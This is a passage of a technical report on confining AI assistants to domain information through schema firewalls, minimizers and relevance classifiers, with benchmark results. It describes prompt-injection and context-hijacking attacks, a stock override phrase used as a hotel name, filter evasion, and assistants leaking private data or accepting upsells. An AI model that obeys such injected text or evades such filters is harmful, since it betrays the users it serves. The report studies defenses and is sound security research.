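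A domain gate also has to act earlier, before the text enters the context. Refusing a later tool call, as FIDES and CaMeL do, or asking the user to approve the assistant's next purchase would come too late. However, a mistake by the gate is much easier to reverse than a payment to a thief, because the developers can discard the conversation and restart from a copy that the controller saved before the leak. This undoes the damage unless the assistant has already written the information into a file or long-term memory, since a model's context doesn't change the model itself.

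### What the quarantined model still reads

When the aim is to stop prompt injection, a quarantined model may read anything because it has no tools. But under a domain-only rule, a model that reads the whole catalogue has suppliers and prices in its context, even if it has no tools. The rule can only apply to the planner, and the complete system still contains a model that can read anything.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, for assistants that negotiate with other companies' agents. They start from the idea that each task defines a context and that messages carry far more than the task needs. One model reads the other agent's entire message and converts it into a set of permitted fields, and only those fields reach the assistant. That model has to understand sales talk to leave it out. Similarly, a model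 that removes mentions of companies from a scientific paper has to know what a company is, so it can't be trained as narrowly as the materials assistant.

Whether this matters depends on why the developers wanted the restriction. If they want a scientist who can't tailor a design to please its inspectors, they may not mind that a separate model reads the catalogue. If they want no capable model to understand both materials and people, they should make the quarantined model small and weak, or replace it with ordinary software. Giving the quarantined model the difficult chemistry because the planner can't read papers would defeat the purpose.

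The quarantined model also causes a problem with labels. Suppose it reads a passage that mentions both a purity and a sponsor, and returns "99.9 percent". Taint tracking gives that answer the join of the labels on everything the model read, which is "outside", so HIDE conceals the purity as well. This caution is justified in Dongol's threat model, where an attacker who controls the quarantined model can make its answer depend on anything in the query, so a purity figure could encode the sponsor's name.

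Before the planner can read the purity, someone has to declare that the answer is in domain, which is a release. Sandhu describes the general form of this exception, in which information may flow from a high label to a sanitizing program and from there to a low label, but not directly from high to low. Designers usually treat such a path as an exception outside the lattice, because a lattice that allowed both steps would also allow the direct flow. A domain gate that edits text is a sanitizing program. The proofs about labels don't cover its judgment, and for mixed text every useful output depends on that judgment.

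### One record from the supplier catalogue

The entry for zirconia powder can show how far the labels are from obvious. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Reason to admit it | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point | 2,715 °C | It is a property of zirconia, whoever sells it | None |
| Purity | 99.9 percent | Impurities change how a coating behaves | It describes one company's product |
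| Price | $140 per kilogram | Cost rules out some materials in practice | It is a fact about a market |
| Delivery time | Six weeks | Some powders take up moisture in transit | It is a fact about logistics |
| Company address | A street in Lyon | The origin of an ore can suggest which impurities to expect | It is a fact about a company |

The melting point should be uncontroversial. Most chemists would probably admit the purity too, since they can't predict how the coating will behave without it. But a strict reader could object that the supplier chose this grade because customers would pay for it, and that another supplier's powder would have a different purity. The formal rule can't settle this, because it requires the context to stay the same when *o* changes but takes the division between *d* and *o* as given. A gate that admits the purity is therefore correct if the developers put purity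 in *d*, but leaks if they put it in *o*.

The two readings of relevance differ most clearly on the price. It is outside the domain if relevance means subject matter. An engineer would reply that choosing a material without regard to cost is bad engineering, and that an assistant unaware of prices will keep recommending scandium compounds that no laboratory can afford. Both positions are reasonable. A developer who wants to keep the assistant ignorant of markets should withhold the price and accept that a person or a separate program will have to reject the expensive suggestions.

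For most requests the delivery time is easier to exclude, because few powders deteriorate in six weeks. It can also hint at the supplier's location. Jajodia, in the volume that Burns edited, considers a similar leak in a database where an aircraft's destination is secret but the fuel it needs is not. The fuel hints at the distance, though a designer might accept the risk because so many destinations need the same amount. A six-week delivery hints that the supplier is far away, and a reader who sees delivery times for several laboratories could narrow down the location.

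Hardly anyone would let the full address into the context. The argument about ores is weak here, since a company's office may be far from the mine and a measured list of impurities would be more useful to the chemist. Making the entry less precise would not fix its relevance. Replacing the street in Lyon with "France" would make the supplier harder to identify, but the assistant would still learn where a company is. Abdelnabi and colleagues reduce precision to protect privacy, so that an assistant booking a trip learns that its user is "departing from the Paris area" but never sees the home address. That works because the assistant needs some location to book the trip, and the developer only has to decide how exact it must be.

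## Can a fixed schema admit only domain information?

Developers who have decided which fields of a catalogue entry belong to the domain can record that decision in a schema, a fixed list of the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. Information with no field in the schema stays out of the context, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The closest existing system is the Language Converter Firewall, the part of Abdelnabi and colleagues' design that reduces an outside agent's messages to permitted fields. They built it to stop manipulation and tested it only on messages between agents, though they suggest the same principle may work for tool outputs.

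### From a message to a list of fields

The schema for travel planning contains four kinds of field.

| Kind of field | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Room type: standard, superior, deluxe, suite or other | The value is on the list |
| Number, date or boolean | Star rating | The value is a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Combined format | Requested dates, written as "date to date" | Each part is a valid date |
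| String | Hotel name | Nothing, because an identifier takes its place |

Suppose a travel agent offers two hotels in Berlin for March 15 to 18, the Marriott Potsdamer Platz at €145 a night and the Hampton Inn at €89. In the same message, the agent mentions that the user seems to work in tech and asks for the user's usual travel budget and employer's name, since corporate rates could save 15 to 20 percent.

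A language model, the converter, reads this message together with the schema and rewrites it as keys and values. In this example it also writes three keys that the schema doesn't contain, for the employer's name, the corporate rates and the savings. The verifier, which is ordinary software, then goes through the result:

```
for each key and value from the converter:
    if the schema has no such key:       drop it
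    if the key takes an enumeration:     keep the value only if it is on the list
    if it takes a number, date, boolean: keep the value only if type and range fit
    if it takes a combined format:       keep the value only if every part passes
    if it takes a string:                replace the value with an identifier
```

The three extra keys disappear, and the assistant reads roughly this:

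```
requested_dates: 2025-03-15 to 2025-03-18
property_name:   hotel_1
star_rating:     4
price_per_night: 145.0
property_name:   hotel_2
star_rating:     3
price_per_night: 89.0
budget_confirmation_needed: yes
```

The schema still admits the question about the budget, because honest travel agents ask it too, but only as a flag with no argument for answering it.

String anonymization has replaced the hotel names with identifiers, which work much like the variables in FIDES. A hotel called "Ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as, say, hotel_3. When the assistant selects hotel_1 in its reply, the firewall restores the real name before sending the reply. Unlike FIDES, the firewall hides every string by default, so nobody has to label the strings first.

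### Why the converter can be untrustworthy

The converter reads the outside agent's text, so an attacker may be able to control what it writes. The guarantee survives this because it rests on the verifier. Let S be the set of all messages that the schema allows, and let V(x) be what the verifier passes on when the converter writes x. For every incoming message *m* and every possible converter *f*,

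V(*f*(*m*)) ∈ S.

This applies even to a converter that obeys the attacker completely, since it can only choose among the messages in S. A rule-based parser could do the conversion, but Abdelnabi and colleagues preferred a model because agents express dates and prices in too many ways to list.

Government networks use a similar check. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, requires agencies with classified systems to validate all data that pass through a content filter and to block whatever fails.

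The verifier catches only errors of form, though, so Abdelnabi and colleagues go too far when they write that it catches any error or manipulation that gets past the converter. If the converter wrongly writes that the Marriott costs €89, the verifier accepts the price because it is a valid number. The formula ensures that the assistant reads only members of S, but the converter and the sender determine which member it reads.

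### Learning the schema from honest conversations

Writing a schema by hand for every domain would be tedious, so a language model drafts it. The model reads conversations in which an assistant deals with an honest outside agent, and creates a key for each kind of information that comes up. It lists the key's possible values if it can, and otherwise specifies a data type. It may use a string only for proper nouns that nobody could list in advance. A person can then review the draft and remove risky keys. The finished schemas have 112 to 217 keys per domain.

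The material used to build the schema excludes conversations with attackers, because a model given a conversation in which an attacker asks for a full medical history might add a key for it. Abdelnabi and colleagues used only eight honest conversations per domain. In a small test with a quarter of the usual material, one of twelve security attacks succeeded, compared with six of twelve when the assistant had no firewall.

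Honest examples are a poor guide to what a domain-only schema should leave out. They help prevent manipulation because honest agents rarely ask for what attackers want. But honest catalogue entries are full of prices and delivery times, so a schema learned from them would have keys for both. Somebody would have to remove those keys from the draft, so the review would no longer be optional and would determine what counts as relevant. This is still much less work than judging every tool output, because a person can read a list of 200 keys in an afternoon and the decision then applies to every later entry.

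Materials scientists already write such lists, though they use them to turn papers into databases with language models. An expert generally designs the schema before the extraction starts, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026). The schema in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) has 47 fields: 14 for composition, 12 for processing, 11 for structure and 10 for properties. A developer could start from a list like this, since none of the four groups is about companies or markets.

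### Results on ConVerse

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark of 864 attacks on assistants that negotiate with outside agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewall on it. The assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 fictional users. It can look through the user's files and use tools such as email and a calendar. The outside agent has a database of 158 to 184 options in each domain, and in the attacks it also has a hidden aim.

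In 611 of the attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private information. The other 253 are security attacks, in which it tries to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes. About 61 percent of these are upselling attempts, and the rest involve harmful emails or canceling existing plans. These attacks resemble ordinary business. In one, a user wants to schedule property viewings around important appointments, and the outside agent proposes canceling a fertility consultation and a marriage counseling session to make house hunting less stressful.

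After each conversation, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, judges whether the attack achieved its written objective. It also counts how many of the required parts the plan contains, and matches the chosen options to ratings that the benchmark's developers generated in advance. The table gives the results of the security attacks on travel planning when GPT-5 is also the assistant.

| Protection | Successful attacks (%) | Plan rating (higher is better) | Required parts in the plan (%) |
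|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 7.71 | 95.4 |
| Converter firewall alone | 1.1 | 8.34 | 94.5 |
| Both firewalls | 3.3 | 8.27 | 97.0 |

The other firewall edits the user's data before it reaches the assistant and mainly protects privacy. Adding it seems to make the assistant slightly less secure, but the difference is about two attacks in ninety, well within the margin of error. With both firewalls, the attack success rate across all three domains fell from 60.4 to 3.4 percent.

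The plans improved under these restrictions, and the small drop in completeness with the converter alone is also within the margin of error. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the assistant does better without sales talk and irrelevant detail. Their explanation is plausible, but every run in this comparison included an attack. An unwanted upgrade probably makes a plan match the user's preferences less well, so some of the improvement may come from stopping the attacks.

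The attacks in the test were also fairly weak. In the benchmark, the outside agent is instructed to give up an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists. A real attacker who knew the schema could keep trying different combinations of valid fields. The guarantee about form would still hold, but the 1 percent figure is a weak prediction of how often such an attacker would succeed.

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined by hand every attack that succeeded against both firewalls. In about three quarters of the security failures, most of them in insurance, the outside agent proposed a real product or add-on that the user didn't need, and the assistant accepted it even though the proposal contained no persuasive language. In the rest, the assistant made the mistake by itself. For example, a user asked it to tell a manager that they would be unavailable, and it emailed the manager details of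 the vacation.

### Correct form, wrong content

An outside agent can also put false information in a valid field. The verifier accepts a made-up price if it is a number in the permitted range. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that the firewall may make such lies harder to spot, because it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging improbable ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

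Values can be wrong without anyone lying. Many materials databases answer queries in a common format called OPTIMADE. *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API* (Evans, Bergsma and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample record for silicon dioxide. It lists oxygen and silicon, in that order, and gives their shares as one third and two thirds. The formula in the same record, O2Si, has two oxygen atoms for each silicon atom, so the shares are swapped. The record would still pass a verifier that checked that each share lies between 0 and 1 and that the shares add up to 1.

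A rule that compares the shares with the formula would catch the mistake. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes an extraction method with similar checks for physical consistency and plausibility. These checks can't catch a wrong value that is plausible, such as a purity of 99.5 percent where the source gives 99.9. Sundaram and colleagues report that the best pipelines based on language models typically have a precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, between the high 80s and the mid-90s in percent. At 90 percent, about 20 of every 200 values an assistant reads would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones.

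For the domain-only rule, the more important limit is that the verifier can't check what a value is about. Suppose a supplier advertises that 98.5 percent of its orders ship on time, and the converter writes "purity_percent: 98.5". The verifier accepts the number because it is in range. The context now depends on a fact about logistics, which breaks the formal rule, but it reveals nothing about shipping to the assistant because the field labels the number as a purity. An accidental mix-up like this puts a false claim about a powder into the context, which harms the chemistry work but reveals little about business. Correct values can reveal more about other subjects. For example, a powder's purity can identify the supplier if only one company sells powder of that purity.

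### One abstract and one catalogue entry

The materials laboratory could start with a schema of a dozen keys. Take an invented abstract from the literature search:

> We plasma-sprayed a coating of zirconia with 8 percent yttria and heated it to 1,200 °C a hundred times. After the last cycle, its thermal conductivity at that temperature was still 1.1 W/(m·K). Unexpectedly, cracks from the early cycles had closed, because silica impurities in the powder had formed a glass that flowed into them. A turbine manufacturer funded this work.

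The remarks column of the catalogue entry for zirconia powder from the supplier in Lyon contains "Grain size 40 nm. Tested at our Lyon plant, ships within six weeks." If the converter makes no mistakes, the assistant reads the values in the last two columns.

| Key | Permitted values | From the abstract | From the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| material | A list of known compounds | zirconia | zirconia |
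| additive | A list of oxides | yttria | |
| additive_percent | 0 to 100 | 8 | |
| form | powder, coating, solid, other | coating | powder |
| process | plasma spraying, sintering, casting, other | plasma spraying | |
| purity_percent | 0 to 100 | | 99.9 |
| grain_size_nm | 1 to 1,000,000 | | 40 |
| property | A list of physical properties | thermal conductivity | melting point |
| value | A number | 1.1 | 2,715 |
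| unit | A list of units | W/(m·K) | °C |
| test_temperature_c | −273 to 4,000 | 1,200 | |
| source | A string, which an identifier replaces | paper_1 | item_1 |

The schema suits the catalogue well. It has no keys for the price, the delivery time or the address, so they stay out, and the assistant still gets everything the developers wanted it to have. That includes the grain size, which is in the remarks column with the shipping time. A single label for the whole column would have admitted both or hidden both. Identifiers also help, because the assistant can ask for item_1 and the controller can place the order with a company whose name the assistant has never received.

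The schema also drops the sponsor from the abstract, as intended. But it has no key for the closing of the cracks, the paper's main discovery, so only another conductivity measurement for a common coating is left. This omission could mislead the assistant. Someone who read the abstract might look for a powder with a little silica in it, while an assistant that has only the table has no reason to avoid the purest powder available.

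The developers could add a key for mechanisms, with values such as "oxidation", "phase change" and "other". The converter would then record this paper's mechanism as "other", and the assistant would learn that something happened but not what. The developers could add "crack closure" once they had heard of it, but an enumeration can only contain what somebody has already thought of. If the key took a string instead, it could hold the whole explanation, but also the sponsor's name or anything else the converter put there. Anonymizing the string doesn't help, because the assistant can book hotel_1 without knowing the hotel's name but has to know what a mechanism is to reason about it.

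Sundaram and colleagues distinguish materials data (single observations) from materials knowledge (the relationships and rules that let researchers predict new cases). One example of such knowledge is the Hall–Petch relation, which connects a metal's strength to its grain size. A schema like the one above carries data, so the assistant can look for relationships in the data it receives, but it can't read the explanations other scientists have found.

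Even the data can lose part of their meaning. The "8 percent yttria" may be the amount the researchers put into the mixture or the amount they measured in the finished coating, and "strength" in a paper can mean at least three different quantities. *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes two earlier pipelines, limited to 18 and 24 properties, for not systematically recording the processing and testing conditions needed to interpret a value. Adding keys would solve such problems one at a time, but each new key would give the converter another chance to make a mistake.

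### What the missing prose costs

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues measured the loss in a similar design. Their quarantined model may send the planner only numbers, booleans and choices from a fixed list. They built three agents this way and compared each with an unprotected version.

| Agent | What the planner gets in place of untrusted text | Tasks completed, unprotected (%) | Tasks completed, protected (%) |
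|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug and the lines of code that may be involved | 68.3 | 45.0 |

No attack succeeded against the protected agents, while between 32 and 99 percent succeeded against the unprotected ones. The restriction did not reduce task success in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or times contain what the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded a third less often under the restriction. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the bug reports, whose plain-language explanations often matter for the repair. They also needed considerable testing to find a schema that worked even this well.

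The materials assistant would do both kinds of work. Choosing a powder by purity and grain size is like finding a free time slot, and a schema should handle it with little loss. Working out why a coating cracked is more like fixing a bug, because the useful clue may be a sentence that doesn't fit any field.

Choosing the fields anew for each tool call can recover such clues. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), a language model states what data it expects from a call, in what format and within what limits, and then extracts only those data from the output. Combined with a further check, this kept the average success rate of AgentDojo's attacks below 1 percent. An assistant studying cracks could ask for an explanation of them. But without a fixed set S, the guarantee no longer holds, and a model that has to choose a powder might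 well include a price among the data it expects.

Yu and colleagues also found that the extraction may not remove an injected instruction when the agent needs a long passage, such as the body of an email. They therefore added a check for whether a text makes the model call a tool. This check wouldn't stop a sponsor's name, because a name alone doesn't prompt a tool call.

Abdelnabi and colleagues rule out their method for a general search engine, because the model has to read whatever text the websites contain. They also expect trouble in open-ended work such as writing code, where more of the fields would have to be strings, and they leave open where the method's limit lies. A fixed schema suits only some of the laboratory's tools. The simulator returns numbers, and most of a catalogue entry fits into fields, but the literature search returns prose about things that nobody knew when the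 developers wrote the schema.

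## Can a model or classifier judge which tool outputs are relevant?

The schema omitted the main finding of the invented coating abstract, that silica impurities had formed a glass that closed the cracks. A person preparing the abstract for the materials assistant would keep that finding and delete only the last sentence, about the turbine manufacturer that funded the work. A gate could do the same with a model that reads each passage and decides what belongs to the domain. The gate could sit at what Kochar and colleagues call an interceptor, a point between the agent and the tool where software can filter or change the traffic.

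A model or classifier can judge sentences that nobody anticipated. But no verifier checks its judgments, so the domain-only rule holds only as often as they are correct. Researchers have mostly tested such models and classifiers on related problems, such as deciding which personal details an assistant may see or whether a user's question is on topic.

### Choosing the data before an outsider speaks

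*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presents an early gate of this kind for assistants that hold a user's personal data and deal with outside companies. The gate is meant to stop an attack called context hijacking. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant table has no reason to reveal the user's age, but the other side can claim that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they are told it. A model that believes the story may decide that revealing the age is now appropriate. The attack works because the model that judges what to share also reads the attacker's text.

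AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, called the minimizer, receives the user's task *t* and all the user's data *U*, and picks out the data that the task needs:

*U*ₘᵢₙ = M(*t*, *U*).

The second model talks to the outside company and has access only to *U*ₘᵢₙ. The company's question isn't an input to the minimizer M, so its wording can't change what M selects. An attacker can still fool the second model, but can get at most *U*ₘᵢₙ from it. If an honest company needs more than that, as when a doctor's office asks about the user's lifestyle, the system refers the request to the user.

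The test used invented users with up to 26 personal details each. On the more clear-cut cases, an ordinary assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94 percent of the details it should have withheld when the outsider asked plainly, but only 45 percent under the hijacking attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97 percent either way, but it gave out only 89 percent of the details the task required, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary assistant. Gemini Ultra wrote the answer key, which the researchers then checked by hand, so its scores are probably a little too high. With GPT-4, AirGapAgent withheld 87 percent under attack.

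These scores measure what the second model said, but for a domain gate, what the minimizer let that model read matters more. On the full set of details and tasks, the minimizer kept out about 90 percent of the details that a task didn't need. It always kept out the social security number, but it let through the user's age half the time and their exercise hours 60 percent of the time. A miss rate of about 10 percent is high for short, labeled fields, which should be easier to judge than a paragraph from a scientific paper.

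The minimizer did much worse when it was given less information about the task. It kept out 90 percent of the unneeded details when given both the general domain and the specific task, such as recommending a movie for tonight, but 57 percent when given only the domain. For movie recommendations the figure fell from 94 to 35 percent, while for a doctor's appointment it stayed at 100 percent.

This result is strong evidence against relying on a judge to work out what is useful without knowing the task. It is weaker evidence against a domain-only rule under which the judge only has to recognize a subject, because the answer key depended on the specific task. For example, a judge told only that it is helping with "recommendations" has good reason to admit the user's favorite food, even if the key counts that as a mistake when the task is to recommend a movie.

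### Coarsening the data

The Data Abstraction Firewall, the half of Abdelnabi and colleagues' design that edits the user's own data, can rewrite an item as well as admit or block it. When the assistant looks something up in the user's files, a separate model rewrites the raw result using a set of rules for the domain, and the assistant reads only the rewritten version. For travel planning, the model replaces an exact age with "adult" and a budget with a range, and removes the spending history.

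A language model drafts these rules by comparing honest conversations with attacks, and they are 54 to 203 lines long per domain. Unlike the schema, the rules require attacks because they must separate necessary from excessive detail. A model given only honest conversations might make them too permissive.

The model that applies the rules receives neither the assistant's query nor the outside agent's messages. Filtering the assistant's replies would be less safe, because the outside agent's messages would already have influenced those replies.

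Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewall on ConVerse's privacy attacks. The table gives the results for travel planning with GPT-5, with and without the schema-based converter.

| Protection | Successful privacy attacks (%) | Required parts in the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 96.6 |
| Abstraction alone | 29.3 | 98.8 |
| Converter alone | 20.7 | 95.6 |
| Both | 7.8 | 95.6 |

The converter reduced disclosures more than the abstraction did, although it removes nothing from the user's files. The assistant could still read all the private data but received fewer persuasive requests for it. The converter alone would therefore do nothing to meet a rule that limits what a model may read.

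The abstraction result is more useful here. Before the converter was added, the assistant disclosed what the attacker wanted in about 29 percent of the attacks. The firewall had almost certainly let those details through, since an assistant can hardly disclose a detail it never received. Adding the converter cut disclosures to 8 percent, but it didn't make the abstraction any better at keeping details out of the context.

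Nearly all the remaining privacy failures had one of two causes. Most often, the assistant shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a rule allowed a general field, such as recent insurance claims, but the stored text also named particular equipment and amounts. This second problem could easily occur with the supplier catalogue, where one remark contains both a grain size and a shipping time. Giving less detail wouldn't help much with a domain-only rule, since a vaguer address is still about a company.

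### Admitting or blocking whole items

Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their two firewalls with a binary filter adapted from AirGapAgent. A model judges in advance whether each item in the user's files is relevant to the trip, and the filter passes on relevant items whole and blocks the rest. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| What the attacker wants | Binary filter | Both firewalls |
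|---|---|---|
| Data that is useful for the trip | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Related but private data | 66.7 | 4.2 |
| Unrelated data | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3 | 5.5 |

This comparison favors the firewalls because they include the converter, which the filter did not have. The test also used the two fictional users whose conversations had supplied the firewalls' rules. Comparing the filter with the abstraction alone would be fairer. The abstraction's figure, measured on a larger group of users, is 29 percent, still less than half of the filter's 67 percent.

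Attackers got unrelated data past the filter surprisingly often, given that a relevance filter should be good at blocking it. The task description covered activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, which probably made many items seem relevant. Personal files also tend to mix useful and private details, so one useful line can lead the filter to admit the whole document. Scientific papers have the same problem. A binary gate would have to either admit the coating abstract, including its sponsor, or exclude it and lose the explanation of the cracks.

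### Comparing a text with what it must not reveal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a model to check text before it leaves an agent. FlowSeal labels a person's sensitive records and tracks which of them the agent may have read. When the agent tries to write to an outside party whom the person hasn't approved, ordinary software stops the call and sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model. This checker outputs one word, "safe" if nothing in the text derives from the records and "blocked" otherwise. The checker isn't given the agent's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check.

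The checker needs the records because a leak may contain no sensitive words. In one attack, an outsider gives the agent a list of true and invented facts about a patient and asks it to delete the wrong ones. The outsider can then learn which facts are true from the entries that remain, even though the agent wrote nothing about the patient.

FlowSeal leaked 0 to 3.3 percent of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers to test how much depends on it. In the attack they used, an outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.

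| Checker | Protected items leaked (%) | Harmless requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Based on the first two rows, the checker let through roughly one in fifty of the leaks that would otherwise have occurred (0.5 / 24.9 ≈ 0.02), and it reduced the share of harmless requests completed by seven percentage points. Its main weakness is that it can miss a sensitive value that the agent has reworded or put inside a longer sentence. It also blocks some harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents.

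The complete FlowSeal system often withholds data even when disclosure is right. In a test where the data's owner would agree to share if asked, it disclosed 33 percent of the records, while four other defenses disclosed between 61 and 86 percent. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agent asking for permission less often.

A domain gate could instead apply this check to incoming text. A quarantined model would read the coating paper and explain in its own words how the cracks closed. The checker would then compare the explanation with a list of facts to exclude, such as the paper's authors, university and sponsor. This could work well when the excluded facts come in a known place, such as a catalogue's price column or the header of a paper. But prose can contain outside information that isn't on any list, such as a remark that the researchers chose yttria because a strike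 had delayed their first choice. A domain gate has to detect anything outside the domain, which is a broader task than determining whether a text derives from certain records, as FlowSeal's checker does.

### Classifiers for off-topic questions

Companies face a simpler version of this problem when customers ask a shopping chatbot to write code. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) defines scoping as making a model answer questions within its domain well and reject all others. The paper compares several ways to do this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of questions to answer and questions to refuse. Circuit breakers train the model in a way that disrupts its internal processing of unwanted requests. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity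 to determine whether to let it answer.

The table gives results for two sets of permitted tasks, one covering language tasks such as summarizing and the other covering mathematics and programming. The off-topic queries are of kinds that didn't appear in training.

| Method | Off-topic queries rejected, language (%) | Off-topic queries rejected, mathematics (%) | Permitted queries rejected, language (%) | Permitted queries rejected, mathematics (%) |
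|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 42 | 28 | 10 | 16 |
| Fine-tuning | 28 | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 79 | 96 | 10 | 16 |
| Probe | 91 | 93 | 19 | 4 |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of query. The probe rejected every off-topic query of a kind it had trained on but missed 7 to 9 percent of those of unfamiliar kinds. A domain gate would constantly encounter unfamiliar material, because nobody can collect examples of everything outside materials science.

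*Scoping LLMs*, a post by Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, tested similar methods on a domain close to the one in this report's example. The aim was to make two small Llama models answer exam questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and refuse all others. Instructions in the prompt failed to do this. Probes distinguished the two groups of questions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but they lowered scores on the permitted questions by 6.5 percentage points for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. With the probes, the models correctly answered at most 5 percent of the questions in any excluded category. The probes may have let through two or three times that share, because without any filter the models answered only a third to a half of their science questions correctly and did about as well on other subjects.

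Few of these methods could serve as a gate, because prompts, fine-tuning and circuit breakers all change what a model does after the text is already in its context. A probe also needs a model to process the text first, so developers would have to run it on a separate copy rather than on the restricted model itself, then discard that copy's context.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes the two error measures that matter for a topic filter. Recall is the share of off-topic items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are off-topic. Precision varies with the share of the material that is off-topic, even for the same filter. Suppose a literature search returns 1,000 passages, of which 100 are off-topic, and a filter has the probe's error rates. With the rates from the mathematics tasks, it would catch 93 of the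 100 off-topic passages and withhold 36 of the 900 on-topic ones, for a precision of 93 / 129 ≈ 72 percent. With the rates from the language tasks, it would catch 91 and withhold 171 on-topic passages, for a precision of 91 / 262 ≈ 35 percent.

Lightweight filters turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close it is to known examples instead of asking a language model to judge it. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested two such filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. One draws a boundary between on-topic and off-topic examples, and the other measures the distance to the average on-topic example. The researchers tried to fool both filters by putting random technical terms from the field in front of off-topic questions.

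With the best of five embedding models, the boundary filter rejected 98 percent of questions with one added term but only 51 percent of those with five. The distance filter rejected at least 98.5 percent throughout, but with another embedding model its rate fell from 55 to 9 percent. The near-perfect result should also be read with some caution, because the test measured only rejections of off-topic questions, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100 percent.

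The technical terms added as a trick in the chatbot's case appear normally in a supplier catalogue, where even a sentence about shipping 99.9 percent pure zirconia powder to Lyon is full of materials vocabulary. A gate based on embeddings would therefore receive text resembling this attack every day, even from honest suppliers.

All these classifiers judge users' questions, and none was tested on tool outputs. A domain gate would probably have higher error rates than those above, because a question is usually short and about one thing, while a page from a paper can change subject in the middle of a sentence.

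### How small error rates add up

Suppose a gate misses 2 percent of the excluded passages it meets, about the rate implied by the FlowSeal experiment, and a task brings it 20 such passages. If the errors are independent, meaning that a miss on one passage makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

One task in three would break the rule. At the probe's miss rates of 7 to 9 percent, 77 to 85 percent of tasks would break it. To keep that share at 1 percent, the gate could miss at most about one excluded passage in 2,000.

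Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that overlooks one sponsor's name in an unusual phrase will probably overlook the next one too. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one leak per task could be anywhere from 2 percent, if the gate always misses all 20 passages or none, to 40 percent, if it never misses more than one. The expected number of leaks per task is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 in every case, so clustered errors would leave more tasks clean but put several excluded passages into the others.

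Developers could add a second judge and admit a passage only if both approve it. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same passage 0.02² = 0.04 percent of the time, and the chance of a leak per task would fall below 1 percent. But two language models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The second judge would also withhold more of the chemistry the assistant should read, for a total of 8 percent if each judge wrongly withheld a different 4 percent.

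### What the judge should see

In the hijacking attack, the party requesting the information also supplies the reason it is relevant. The restricted model in the materials laboratory is in the same position, and it can cause trouble without being hostile. While investigating an impurity, it might search for "origin of the silica in this powder". A judge that reads this query could reasonably decide that the supplier's address is relevant, and each such search would widen the domain a little.

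A judge that sees only the passage and a fixed set of rules, like the model in the Data Abstraction Firewall, can't be persuaded this way. It is also easier to test because its decisions don't depend on the conversation. Developers can measure its errors on a stored collection of passages and expect similar results in use, as long as the new passages are similar.

The isolated judge lacks information that would sometimes help. It can't determine which meaning of an ambiguous passage fits the assistant's task, or that a paper about polymers is useless for a ceramic coating. Admitting the polymer paper wastes space but doesn't break a rule based on subject matter. If relevance means usefulness for the task, however, the judge has to be given the task, as the AirGapAgent results show. An isolated judge also has no record of what the gate has already admitted, so it can't withhold a passage that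 is revealing only in combination with earlier ones.

AirGapAgent offers a compromise in which the judge could read the researchers' original request, written before any tool ran, but none of the restricted model's later queries. The request establishes that the work concerns ceramic coatings, and nothing the model reads afterward can change it. If the work took an unexpected turn, the gate would have to prompt a person to widen the request. Such interruptions are manageable when booking a restaurant, but they would be frequent in research.

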